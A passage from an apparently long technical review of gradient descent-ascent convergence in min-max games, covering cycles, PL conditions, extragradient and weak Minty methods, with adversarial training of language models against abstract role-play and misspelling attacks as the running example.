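| 1 | 10 | about 0.02 | about 460 |
| 1 | 100 | about 0.0002 | about 46,000 |

Mescheder and colleagues also computed these eigenvalues for a small GAN trained to imitate eight clusters of points. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues had real parts close to zero. In their 20,000-step run with simultaneous updates, the GAN's output jumped from cluster to cluster and never converged.

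If a = 0 and b is not zero, simultaneous GDA spirals outward at every step size. This happens at some legitimate solutions, such as the origin of −x² + 5xy − y². The previous section showed that the origin is a local minimax point, but the Jacobian there has eigenvalues ±i√21, so GDA with equal step sizes cannot converge to it. Unequal step sizes can change this. At a local Nash equilibrium that passes the second-derivative test, S is positive definite, so every a is positive and GDA converges from nearby starts if η is small enough. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) uses the same eigenvalue test to analyse GAN training.

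The test also shows how a KL penalty can help. Close to the reference model, the penalty grows roughly with the squared distance from it, which adds curvature to S. A simple imitation is

f(x, y) = xy + (β/2)(x² − y²),

whose Jacobian has eigenvalues β ± i. GDA now converges if η < 2β/(1 + β²), which is about 0.1 for β = 0.05 and about 0.02 for β = 0.01. These values assume an interaction of strength 1, so they can't be carried over to language models, but they illustrate why a weak penalty only works with small steps. Mescheder and colleagues' own remedy, consensus optimisation, penalises both players for the squared length of F. On f = xy this produces exactly the same field, with their penalty coefficient in place of β.

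### Periodic orbits and false solutions in non-convex games

Eigenvalues describe the dynamics only near a stationary point. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) proves that cycles can fill much larger regions, even when f is neither convex in x nor concave in y. It studies hidden bilinear games, in which each player's parameters pass through a smooth function, such as a network, whose outputs enter a bilinear game.

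The defender in the first section, which was weak against role-play and disguised spelling, can serve as an example. Suppose the attacker sends role-play prompts with probability q(y) and disguised spelling otherwise. The defender guards against role-play with probability p(x) and against disguised spelling otherwise, and an attack succeeds if the defender guarded against the wrong kind. The success probability is

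f(x, y) = ½ − 2(p(x) − ½)(q(y) − ½).

At the equilibrium of this hidden game, both probabilities are ½. The functions p and q may be complicated and depend on many parameters, but the gradient flow has a simple form:

dx/dt = 2(q − ½)∇p, dy/dt = −2(p − ½)∇q.

The defender's parameters can only move forwards or backwards along the gradient of p. They therefore stay on one curve, and the value of p determines where on the curve they are. The same is true of the attacker, so the whole motion reduces to the two numbers p and q. Flokas and colleagues found that the flow keeps the following quantity constant, much as a frictionless pendulum keeps its energy:

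H = ∫ (s − ½)/‖∇p‖² ds + ∫ (s − ½)/‖∇q‖² ds,

where the first integral runs from ½ to p and the second from ½ to q. H is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so a run that starts away from the equilibrium can never reach it. If neither player starts at a stationary point of its own function, and both can reach ½ along their curves, the orbit is periodic. The defender shifts towards guarding against role-play, the attacker switches to disguised spelling, the defender follows, and the sequence repeats without ever dying down.

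The averages of p and q over time still converge to ½, but they are averages of behaviour, not of weights. To benefit from them, a developer would have to deploy a checkpoint picked at random from the whole run.

With more than two options per player, the orbits need not be exactly periodic. Flokas and colleagues proved Poincaré recurrence for the case where each option's probability is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function rising from 0 to 1) of its own parameter. In the same setting, simultaneous GDA with finite steps never decreases H, so it doesn't bring the players closer to equilibrium, as with f = xy.

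The flow can also converge to a point that does not solve the game. Suppose that p has a local maximum of 0.3 and q has a local maximum of 0.9. From nearby starting points, the defender guards against role-play as much as it can, the attacker sends role-play as often as it can, and both stop there. Attacks then succeed 66% of the time, compared with 50% at the hidden game's equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues proved that false solutions of this kind can attract a set of starting points with positive volume, in both continuous and discrete time.

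### Cycles that attract

The circles of f = xy are fragile. The flow neither pulls the players towards a particular circle nor pushes them away, so small differences between methods decide the outcome. Simultaneous GDA spirals outward, for example, while extragradient spirals inward. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed that a slight change to the game can produce a cycle that captures all of these methods. Their first example is

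f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

with a small ε > 0. Under the flow, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Over one lap of a nearly circular orbit of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. The two effects balance when r² = 4/3. Closer in, the players drift outward, and further out, they drift inward, so the flow approaches a cycle of radius about 1.15. The only stationary point is the origin, which is unstable.

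This game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The defender's best choice is x = 0, where the attacks y = 1 and y = −1 tie, but gradient steps can't stop at (0, 1) or (0, −1). The two-weight network has the same difficulty. The cycle shows that "almost bilinear" games can behave very differently from bilinear ones, although there was no pure-strategy equilibrium for the players to reach.

Hsieh and colleagues proved that simultaneous GDA, alternating GDA with any fixed number of updates per turn, and extragradient all end up following the same flow when their step sizes shrink to zero at a suitable rate. The differences between these methods matter for f = xy, where the flow is neutral, but changing the method doesn't help when there is an attracting cycle, because the differences vanish as the steps shrink and are too weak to counter the attraction. A run that starts close enough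 to such a cycle converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if the steps are small enough. In simulations with a constant step size of 0.01, GDA and extragradient also ended up around the cycle.

Two other methods, consensus optimisation and Adam (a popular optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter), escaped but converged to the origin. This is a bad solution because y is a local minimum of f there, so the attacker has found the weakest attack in the neighbourhood.

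### What noise changes

Training uses noisy gradients, which can help a single learner by pushing it off unstable stationary points. Hsieh and colleagues proved that in games, if the noise is bounded and acts in every direction, the probability of converging to an unstable point or an unstable cycle is zero. In minimisation, this leaves mostly local minima to converge to, but in a game, the players can also converge to an attracting cycle. In the first example, noise pushes the players off the origin, and the flow then carries them to the cycle around it.

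An unstable cycle can also act as a barrier, as in Hsieh and colleagues' second example:

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + g(x) − g(y), with g(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

This game has a stable stationary point near (0.08, 0.41). An unstable cycle surrounds the point, and an attracting cycle surrounds both. A run that starts outside the unstable cycle moves away from the stationary point and towards the outer cycle. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that noisy versions of the usual methods are very unlikely to find the point.

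Hsieh and colleagues call this point desirable, which is doubtful because the second derivative f_yy there is about +0.37. The attacker could therefore raise the loss by moving in either direction, so the point is not a local minimax point. The example shows that gradient methods can miss a stable point, but not that they miss a good one. Hsieh and colleagues also left open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training, since their examples are polynomials in two variables.

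### Cycling under the PL condition

Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, constructed a game that satisfies the PL condition for both players, not only the attacker, and has a global Nash equilibrium that the players do not reach.

Mourrat's theorem states that there is an infinitely differentiable function f on the square [−1, 1]² with these properties:

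- Its only stationary point is the origin, where f(0, y) ≤ f(0, 0) ≤ f(x, 0) for all x and y.
- It satisfies the PL condition for both players, with one constant for the whole square.
- From every start in some open set, the GDA flow is periodic.

The PL condition guarantees that either player would reach its best response if the other player's strategy stayed fixed. It doesn't limit how far that best response moves when the other player's strategy changes, so both players can keep adjusting without converging.

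The construction begins with a simpler test for the PL condition. For a smooth, non-constant function of one variable on a closed interval, the condition holds exactly when the second derivative is positive wherever the first derivative is zero. A two-player game on a square therefore satisfies the condition if f_xx > 0 wherever f_x = 0 and f_yy < 0 wherever f_y = 0. On a contour map of f, f_x is zero where a level line runs horizontally, and f_y is zero where it runs vertically. The PL condition mainly restricts the level lines at those points, leaving a lot of freedom in how they run elsewhere.

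Mourrat uses this freedom in three steps.

1. He draws the level lines before choosing any values for f. They follow the vector field v = ((γy − x)m₁, (y + γx)m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are positive functions that equal 1 near the origin and grow with the square of the distance further out. The level lines are horizontal only where y = −γx and vertical only where x = γy, whatever the exact form of m₁ and m₂.
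2. He then assigns a value to each level line. Apart from the origin itself, a line either crosses those two straight lines exactly once in total or never crosses them and runs into the origin. A line that crosses gets the value of (γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y² at the crossing, and the others get the value 0. The resulting f is smooth, is stationary only at the origin and passes the PL test for both players.
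3. He chooses m₁, m₂ and γ so that, far from the origin, the GDA flow keeps a quantity constant. With γ ≈ 0.253, the solution of γ³ + γ² + γ = 1/3, this quantity is E = 3x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² − 4xy³ + 3y⁴.

E stays constant along the flow because its gradient is proportional to (−v₁, v₂), while the flow moves in the direction (−f_x, f_y). Their inner product is proportional to v₁f_x + v₂f_y, which is zero because v is tangent to the level curves of f. The level curves of E are closed loops around the origin, shaped like rounded squares tilted by 22.5 degrees. Since f has no stationary point on these loops, the flow goes round them forever. Rescaling then fits the construction into [−1, 1]².

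These orbits also prove that the field is not monotone. In a monotone game, the flow never moves away from a solution, but on a rounded-square orbit the players' joint strategy moves away from the origin as it approaches each corner.

Near the origin, the game looks harmless. Before rescaling, f equals (γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y² there, which is the earlier example of a penalised game with β = γ. The Jacobian has eigenvalues γ ± i, so simultaneous GDA is locally stable for

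η < 2γ/(1 + γ²) ≈ 0.476.

Players who start close to the equilibrium converge to it, while players who start further out circle it indefinitely. A stability test at the equilibrium would not reveal this cycling. Mourrat proves that the flow converges from every start close enough to the stationary point if f is twice continuously differentiable, satisfies the PL condition for both players and isn't constant along either axis through that point.

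Making the defender's problem convex doesn't remove the cycles either. Mourrat replaces f with e^(βf)/β, where β is now a large constant. This multiplies both players' gradients by the same positive factor, so the flow traces the same orbits at a different speed. The second derivative in x becomes (f_xx + βf_x²)e^(βf). For large enough β, it is positive throughout the square, because f_xx is positive where f_x is zero. The game is then strongly convex for the defender and still satisfies the PL condition for the attacker.

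In 2026, Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien settled an open question by showing that the natural gradient flow does not always converge in games where players choose probability distributions and are penalized for concentrating them. This penalty works like a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The result does not transfer directly to language models, because probability moves continuously through space in the games they studied.

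Mourrat's theorem about the PL condition applies only to continuous time. He expects discrete GDA to fail in the same way but leaves the proof to future work. For simultaneous steps, a simple argument supports him. In the outer region, where the flow keeps E constant, each GDA step follows a tangent to a level curve of E. Because E is convex, the step cannot lower it. So while the players remain in this region, simultaneous GDA can only stay on the same loop or drift outward, as it does for f = xy.

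## Conditions weaker than monotonicity, and extragradient methods

The players in Mourrat's game circle the equilibrium even though both satisfy the PL condition, which describes each player's problem separately. Ruling out cycling therefore requires a condition on the whole field F, and usually a method other than GDA, which diverges even on the monotone game f = xy.

### The proximal-point step

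GDA follows the gradient at the point it leaves. The proximal-point method follows the gradient at the point it reaches:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t+1)).

The unknown z(t+1) appears on both sides, so each step requires solving an equation. Its solution is the equilibrium of a modified game in which both players pay for moving away from their current positions:

f(x, y) + ‖x − x(t)‖²/(2η) − ‖y − y(t)‖²/(2η).

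*Revisiting Inexact Fixed-Point Iterations for Min-Max Problems* (2024) notes that this game is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y if η is small enough. It is then much easier to solve than the original.

Moving the gradient term to the left-hand side and squaring gives the new distance to a solution z\*:

‖z(t+1) − z\*‖² = ‖z(t) − z\*‖² − 2η⟨F(z(t+1)), z(t+1) − z\*⟩ − η²‖F(z(t+1))‖².

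In the corresponding formula for GDA, the last term has a plus sign and represents overshoot. Here it has a minus sign and brings the players closer to the solution. On f = xy, each GDA step multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1 + η²), and each proximal step divides it by the same factor.

### Extragradient and optimistic GDA

A simple way to approximate the proximal step is to guess its end point w, starting with w = z, and repeatedly replace w with z − ηF(w). Let L be the Lipschitz constant of F, the smallest number for which ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ always holds. Each replacement multiplies the error in w by at most ηL, so the guesses converge if η < 1/L. Stopping after one replacement gives GDA. Stopping after two gives extragradient, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976:

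w(t) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)),

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(w(t)).

The first line takes a look-ahead step, and the second returns to z(t) and makes the actual update. Each step needs two evaluations of F. For language models, each evaluation means generating and scoring a batch of attacks and answers, so the compute per step roughly doubles.

Optimistic GDA avoids the second evaluation by reusing the gradient from the previous look-ahead:

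w(t) = z(t) − ηF(w(t−1)),

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(w(t)).

Eliminating z turns this into a single rule, w(t+1) = w(t) − η[2F(w(t)) − F(w(t−1))]. The players extrapolate from the last two gradients, so they must store the earlier one. Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026) recall in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* that both methods converge on monotone fields with a finite L. After k steps, the squared gradient norm ‖F‖² at the last iterate is of order 1/k, so making the gradient ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

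### Five conditions on the field

The proofs for these methods also cover some non-monotone fields. In the table below, μ is positive, ρ is non-negative, and z\* is one fixed game-stationary point. The last column gives a game that meets the condition in its row but not the condition above it.

| Condition | Requirement for all z and z′ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ‖z − z′‖² | x² + xy − y² |
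| Monotone | ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0 | xy |
| Negatively comonotone | ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖² | −0.05x² + xy + 0.05y² |
| Minty | ⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 | x²y² |
| Weak Minty | ⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖² | the sum of the previous two games, with separate variables |

Any monotone field with a stationary point meets the last three conditions. Negative comonotonicity and the Minty condition each imply the weak Minty condition, but neither implies the other, so the conditions can't all be ranked by strength. Böhm (2023), in *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions*, describes negative comonotonicity and the Minty condition as generalising monotonicity in different directions.

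The game −0.05x² + xy + 0.05y² has F = (−0.1x + y, −x − 0.1y). At every point z, ⟨F(z), z⟩ = −0.1‖z‖² and ‖F(z)‖² = 1.01‖z‖². The Minty condition therefore fails at the only stationary point, the origin. Because F is linear, the same calculation applies to differences between points, so the game is negatively comonotone with ρ = 0.1/1.01 ≈ 0.099.

*Optimistic Dual Extrapolation for Coherent Non-monotone Variational Inequalities* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the opposite case, x²y². Its field is F(z) = (2xy², −2x²y), and ⟨F(z), z⟩ = 0 everywhere, so the origin meets the Minty condition. Between the points (h, 0) and (h, h), the inner product of the differences in F and z is −2h⁴, and the squared norm of the difference in F is 8h⁶. Negative comonotonicity would therefore need ρ ≥ 1/(4h²), which no fixed ρ satisfies as h shrinks to zero.

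A less artificial example led to the weak Minty condition. Daskalakis and colleagues had noticed that extragradient converged on von Neumann's ratio game, a small reinforcement-learning game, even though the Minty condition failed. *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan, 2020) introduced the weak Minty condition and gave an instance of the ratio game that satisfies it but satisfies neither the Minty condition nor negative comonotonicity.

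Lee and Kim (2021), in *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, describe when a game with the wrong curvature can still be negatively comonotone. It is enough that, for some number η larger than any wrong-way curvature,

f_xx + f_xy(ηI − f_yy)⁻¹f_yx and −f_yy + f_yx(ηI + f_xx)⁻¹f_xy

have no negative eigenvalues. The game is then negatively comonotone with ρ = 1/η. The second term in each expression grows with the interaction between the players, so a strong interaction can compensate for a defender's loss that curves downward or an attacker's that curves upward. In the example above, the test passes for η up to 10.1, which gives the same ρ ≈ 0.099.

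### Where GDA diverges and extragradient converges

On f(x, y) = −0.05x² + xy + 0.05y², every method discussed so far rotates the players around the origin and changes their distance from it by a fixed factor per step in the long run. At η = 0.5 the factors are:

| Method | Factor per step | Evaluations of F per step |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1.163 | 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.973 | 2 |
| Optimistic GDA | 0.967 | 1 |
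| Exact proximal point | 0.931 | requires solving an equation |

The Jacobian's eigenvalues are λ = −0.1 ± i. Each step multiplies the distance by |1 − ηλ| under GDA, |1 − ηλ + η²λ²| under extragradient and 1/|1 + ηλ| under the proximal method. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of 3.6 million under GDA and shrunk to about 6% of its starting value under extragradient.

Reducing the step size, the usual remedy for instability, makes extragradient fail here. It converges only for η between about 0.23 and 0.73. At η = 0.1, the distance grows by half a percent per step, because with small steps extragradient follows the gradient flow, and the flow spirals outward. The proximal method has a similar threshold. Under the weak Minty condition, its distance formula gives

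‖z(t+1) − z\*‖² ≤ ‖z(t) − z\*‖² − η(η − 2ρ)‖F(z(t+1))‖²,

so progress is certain only if η > 2ρ, which is about 0.198 in this game. This also explains how these methods can avoid the attracting cycles that Hsieh and colleagues studied. Their theorem covers step sizes that shrink to zero, and a step that stays long does not have to follow the flow.

### A long look-ahead and a short update

Long steps can also overshoot. At η = 1/L, extragradient multiplies the distance in this example by 1.199 per step. Diakonikolas and colleagues solved the problem with a method called EG+, which uses different lengths for the look-ahead and the update:

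w = z − γF(z), z⁺ = z − αγF(w), with 0 < α < 1.

They chose γ = 1/L and α = ½. In the example, this turns growth by 1.199 into shrinkage by 0.818.

A short calculation shows why this works. From the definition of w,

⟨F(w), z − z\*⟩ = ⟨F(w), w − z\*⟩ + γ⟨F(w), F(z)⟩.

The weak Minty condition at w says that the first term on the right is at least −ρ‖F(w)‖². If γ ≤ 1/L, then F(w) differs from F(z) by at most ‖F(z)‖, and squaring that inequality gives ⟨F(w), F(z)⟩ ≥ ½‖F(w)‖². Together,

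⟨F(w), z − z\*⟩ ≥ (γ/2 − ρ)‖F(w)‖².

If γ > 2ρ, a small step from z against F(w) therefore moves towards z\*, even where a step against F(z) would move away from it. Including the overshoot of the update gives

‖z⁺ − z\*‖² ≤ ‖z − z\*‖² − αγ²(1 − 2ρ/γ − α)‖F(w)‖².

The distance falls as long as α < 1 − 2ρ/γ. The look-ahead step γ must therefore be longer than 2ρ to give a useful direction, and the update along that direction must be short enough to satisfy the bound on α. Since γ can be at most 1/L, the argument covers every ρ below 1/(2L).

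Summing these inequalities over k steps shows that the smallest ‖F(w)‖² among the iterates is at most of order 1/k. The bound also holds on average for an iterate drawn at random from the run, but it gives no rate for the last iterate. With exact gradients, a developer can find the iterate with the smallest ‖F(w)‖ by recording this norm at each step, though that iterate may not be the most robust defender.

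Diakonikolas and colleagues proved convergence for ρ < 1/(8L). Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, raised this limit to 1/(2L). They also showed that with a fixed α and γ = 1/L, EG+ fails on some game whenever ρ ≥ (1 − α)/(2L), so α = ½ cannot guarantee convergence once ρ reaches 1/(4L). Their proof uses the same family of quadratic games as the worked example.

The papers state these limits differently because they define ρ differently. Diakonikolas et al. and Böhm use ρ/2 in place of ρ, which doubles their constants to 1/(4L) and 1/L, respectively. Pethick et al. and Lee and Kim use the opposite sign for ρ, so they require ρ > −1/(2L).

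### Constraints and unknown constants

Perturbations of an image must stay within a set range, so adversarial training needs a version with constraints. In Pethick and colleagues' version, w is the projection of z − γF(z) onto the allowed set, and the update becomes

z⁺ = z + α[(w − γF(w)) − (z − γF(z))].

Without constraints, this method is EG+. Only the points w, not the points z, are guaranteed to satisfy the constraints, so the points w are the ones to keep.

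Their adaptive version also chooses α automatically. By the weak Minty condition at w, z\* lies in the half-space of points p with ⟨F(w), w − p⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(w)‖². The current point z lies outside this half-space, and the method sets the length of the update by projecting z onto it. Another variant, CurvatureEG+, replaces 1/L with a local estimate based on the Jacobian at z and shortens the look-ahead if F changes too quickly along it. Where F changes more slowly than L allows, γ can be much larger than 1/L, and convergence then only requires ρ < γ/2 at every step.

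Several recent papers also try to do without a known or finite L. *Extragradient Method for (L₀, L₁)-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems* (2025) allows the local Lipschitz constant to grow with the gradient, roughly as L₀ + L₁‖F‖, and shortens the steps accordingly. Under the weak Minty condition the best iterate still improves like 1/k, but the admissible ρ depends on the starting distance d from the solution. The proof requires

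4ρ < ν/[L₀(1 + L₁d·exp(L₁d))], where ν ≈ 0.567.

At L₁d = 3, the permitted ρ is about 61 times smaller than when the method starts very close to the solution, so in practice the guarantee is local.

Other adaptive methods need stronger assumptions about the field. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) presents methods that need no problem constants and have guarantees for the last iterate, but only on monotone fields. *Parameter-Free Adaptive Extragradient Methods for Generalized-Smooth Variational Inequalities* (2026) replaces monotonicity with quasi-sharpness, which requires the field to point away from the solutions by an amount that grows with the distance from them. Quasi-sharpness is stronger than the Minty condition, so it excludes the worked example.

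### Noisy gradients

Stochastic methods usually suppress noise by shrinking their steps, but here the look-ahead step has to stay longer than 2ρ. One remedy is to average more samples per step. Böhm's OGDA+, a version of optimistic GDA with a shortened update, allows ρ up to the same limit of 1/(2L) as EG+ with one gradient per step, but its stochastic form needs larger batches as the target accuracy tightens. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) proves that, for a similar method, the smallest squared gradient norm among K iterates shrinks at a rate of 1/K, using batches that grow in proportion to K. The total number of samples then grows like K², so making the gradient ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many samples.

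Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023) showed in *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size* that keeping the look-ahead fixed and shrinking only the update works for linear fields but can fail otherwise. It can fail because the average of F over the noisy look-ahead points can differ from F at their average, even when the points are correct on average. The paper's simplest example is the monotone game (x − 0.9)(y − 0.9) with x and y between −1 and 1, where the players reach only a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on the look-ahead length.

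Their remedy, called BC-SEG+, carries part of the previous look-ahead forward and corrects it with the current sample:

w(t) = z(t) − γF̂(z(t)) + (1 − α(t))[w(t−1) − z(t−1) + γF̂(z(t−1))].

Here F̂ is the noisy gradient, and both evaluations use the same random sample. The update uses a third evaluation, at w(t) with a new sample. If α(t) shrinks like 1/√t, the expected squared gradient norm at a randomly chosen iterate falls like 1/√k. If α(t) shrinks like 1/t and every stationary point satisfies the weak Minty inequality, the last iterate converges to a stationary point with probability 1. The range of ρ approaches γ/2 as α shrinks, the same as without noise.

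An image classifier can use the same sample twice by reusing a batch of images. This is harder for language models that generate their own training data, because the distribution of their texts changes with their parameters. Computing a gradient for the old parameters would require either generating new texts or reweighting the existing ones.

Jeong and Otsuka instead combine gradients from successive steps to reduce noise, and test each step size on the batch that produced it. They prove that about ε⁻³ samples are enough to reach a gradient of size ε, compared with ε⁻⁴ for BC-SEG+. The proof assumes that F(z)ᵀJ(z)F(z) ≥ μ‖F(z)‖² for some μ > 0, although the abstract presents the result as one for general Lipschitz fields. The left side is zero on f = xy and −0.1‖F‖² on the worked example, so the theorem covers neither game. In their experiments, however, the method was also stable on bilinear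 games.

### Faster rates for the last iterate

Negative comonotonicity is stronger than the weak Minty condition, and it allows a faster method. Lee and Kim's fast extragradient, or FEG, adds an anchor to a two-length extragradient step: at step k, the players are also pulled back towards their starting point z(0) with weight 1/(k + 1). For ρ < 1/(2L), the last iterate satisfies

‖F(z(k))‖² ≤ 4‖z(0) − z\*‖² / [(1/L − 2ρ)²k²].

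Making the gradient ten times smaller now takes ten times as many steps instead of a hundred.

Sohrabi and colleagues explain that a gradient step of length a with anchor weight b is the same as an ordinary step on the field F(z) + (b/a)(z − z(0)). If F is monotone, this field is strongly monotone, which damps the rotation, and the anchor's distortion of the field disappears as b falls to zero. In fine-tuning, z(0) would be the model before training, so the anchor would act like a gradually fading penalty for moving away from the reference model.

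*Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) extends FEG to constrained games with the same range of ρ. It also gives a second method whose iterates provably converge to a single solution, but only for ρ ≤ 1/(20L). *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2022) achieves the fast rate with one new gradient per step, but only for a much smaller range, ρ ≤ 1/(60L).

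Methods can handle values of ρ beyond 1/(2L) by approximating the proximal step more closely. *Revisiting Inexact Fixed-Point Iterations for Min-Max Problems* covers negatively comonotone games with ρ < 1/L. A full proximal step needs η > 2ρ, but a method that moves only part of the way towards the proximal point needs only η > ρ. In each outer step, an inner loop approximately solves the modified game. *Stable Nonconvex-Nonconcave Training via Linear Interpolation* (2023) also uses partial moves and proves last-iterate results under negative comonotonicity.

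| Method | Condition | ρ must be below | ‖F‖² after k steps | Iterate | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | monotone | n/a | 1/k | last | 2 |
| EG+, original proof | weak Minty | 1/(8L) | 1/k | best or random | 2 |
| EG+, adaptive α | weak Minty | 1/(2L) | 1/k | best | 2 |
| OGDA+ | weak Minty | 1/(2L) | 1/k | best | 1 |
| BC-SEG+, noisy gradients | weak Minty | 1/(2L) | 1/√k | random | 3 |
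| FEG | negatively comonotone | 1/(2L) | 1/k² | last | 2 |
| Inexact proximal steps with anchor | negatively comonotone | 1/L | 1/k² | last | inner loop |

Faster methods tolerate less noise here too. In the monotone case, Lee and Kim found that FEG accumulates errors unless the variance of the gradient noise falls like 1/k. Sohrabi and colleagues removed that requirement in 2026 with a method that uses one noisy sample per step. The expected squared gradient norm at its last iterate is of order 1/√k, but the proof also assumes a monotone field. Böhm calls it an open question whether the 1/k² rate is possible under the weak Minty condition alone.

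### Convergence to a point neither player wants

In the worked example, extragradient converges to the origin, where each player could gain by moving in either direction. With the attacker at y = 0, the defender's loss is −0.05x², which is highest at x = 0. With the defender at x = 0, the loss is 0.05y², which is lowest at y = 0, the attacker's worst choice. The origin is therefore neither a local Nash equilibrium nor a local minimax point. GDA is unstable, but it does move away from the origin.

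How much this hurts the defender depends on the allowed choices. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss Φ(x) is |x| + 0.05 − 0.05x², which is smallest at x = 0. The defender therefore ends at its most robust choice, although the final attack it faced was the weakest one. If the defender can instead range from −30 to 30 while the attacker stays between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is still 0.05 at x = 0 but about −15 at x = 30. An extragradient run that starts at (0.5, 0) with η = 0.5 follows the same path in both cases and ends at the origin, where F = 0, so the run can't be used to tell whether the defender has reached its most robust choice.

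This weakness also affects some of the tests in the literature. Lee and Kim's demonstration game is −x²/6 + (2√2/3)xy + y²/6, on which FEG converges while EG+ and other methods diverge. It has the same wrong-way curvature as the worked example, so FEG succeeds in finding a point that both players would leave. Pethick and colleagues offer a better case:

f(x, y) = xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y), with ψ(s) = 2s⁶/21 − s⁴/3 + s²/3,

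where both numbers lie between −4/3 and 4/3. The origin is a global Nash equilibrium and meets the weak Minty condition, although the flow also has an attracting cycle. In their simulations with noise, stochastic extragradient with shrinking steps was caught in the cycle, while a version with a fixed look-ahead escaped.

The weak Minty condition therefore helps a method reach a stationary point but does not determine whether that point is a good one. The order of play may matter more. *Semi-Anchored Multi-Step Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Composite Minimax Problems* (2021) describes a method in which the attacker takes several steps for each defender step, and proves that it converges under the weak Minty condition. It also cites preliminary work suggesting that such methods may find better stationary points than methods in which both players move simultaneously.

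### Whether a neural network can satisfy the weak Minty condition

Verifying the condition requires knowing a solution z\* and minimising ⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩/‖F(z)‖² over all z. For a network, this minimisation is a non-convex problem in all of both players' parameters. Pethick and colleagues solved it with computer algebra for two-variable games. In the game with ψ above, ρ is about 0.120 and the limit 1/(2L) is about 0.165, so the condition holds. In Hsieh and colleagues' second example, where two cycles surround a stable point, ρ is at least 0.478 and the limit is about 0.040, so the condition fails. CurvatureEG+ still converged to the stable point in simulations, though the attacker's curvature there has the wrong sign. Pethick and colleagues left applications to GANs for future work.

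Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the condition only needs to hold within twice EG+'s starting distance from z\*, because EG+ stays in that region. But even this local version fails for the two-weight network with loss ½(ab(1 + y) − 1)².

Let z\* be the solution a = b = 1, y = 0. At a = 1.1, b = 0.90918 and y = 0, the product ab is 1.0001, so the network is almost perfect and its gradient is tiny. The inner product ⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ is about −9 × 10⁻⁷, while ‖F(z)‖² is only about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The weak Minty condition would need ρ to be at least 30, but the limit on ρ is at most 1/6 because L is at least 3 near the solution. The required ρ grows without bound as ab approaches 1. This also happens arbitrarily close to z\*, and every other choice of z\* has the same problem.

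This happens because the solutions form a curved surface. A player near one part of the surface should move to the nearest solution, which can slightly increase its distance from the particular solution z\*. The weak Minty condition allows such an increase only in proportion to ‖F‖², which shrinks faster than the increase as the player nears the surface. Large networks usually have many equivalent solutions, so the same difficulty is likely to arise there. The condition for z\* also fails near any isolated second stationary point with an invertible Jacobian, again because ‖F‖² shrinks faster than the increase in distance.

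The condition is sufficient for convergence, but for networks it appears to be far from necessary. With the attacker fixed at y = 0, gradient descent on the two-weight network still reaches a solution when it starts nearby.

A developer could still look for violations by saving checkpoints during training, treating the last one as z\*, and computing ⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩/‖F(z)‖² at the others. The most negative value would give a lower bound on ρ for that choice of z\*, subject to noise in the gradients. This test could rule out a guarantee for the run but not establish one, because it checks only points the run visited.

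Zhao, Zhu and Zhang (2025) avoid Minty-type conditions in *New Classes of Non-monotone Variational Inequality Problems*. They show that f = x²y with y ≤ 0 has solutions, but none satisfies the weak Minty condition. Their method minimises a gap function, which is zero at the solutions of the variational inequality and positive elsewhere. Under further conditions on the gap function, the method converges linearly from a suitable starting point, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per step.

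A one-variable example from the same paper shows the drawback of descending the gap function. A player with the field F(x) = −x on the interval from −1 to 1 is minimising −x²/2, so it should move to an end of the interval. The gap function is zero at both ends, but it is also zero at x = 0, the player's worst choice, and descending it from anywhere between −2/3 and 2/3 leads to 0.

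## Letting the attacker adapt faster than the defender

The extragradient methods of the previous section can converge to a point where the attacker has found its weakest attack. They treat the two players alike, whereas in adversarial training the attacker responds after seeing the defender. Two-timescale GDA reflects this order of play by giving the attacker larger steps than the defender, with a timescale ratio τ greater than 1.

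If the attacker moves fast enough, y stays close to a best attack on the current x. At a best attack, the gradient of f in x equals the gradient of the worst-case loss Φ (Danskin's theorem), so the defender is approximately doing gradient descent on Φ. This rules out cycling, because a defender that keeps lowering Φ can't return to an earlier position.

### A game in which the ratio decides the outcome

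Consider the game

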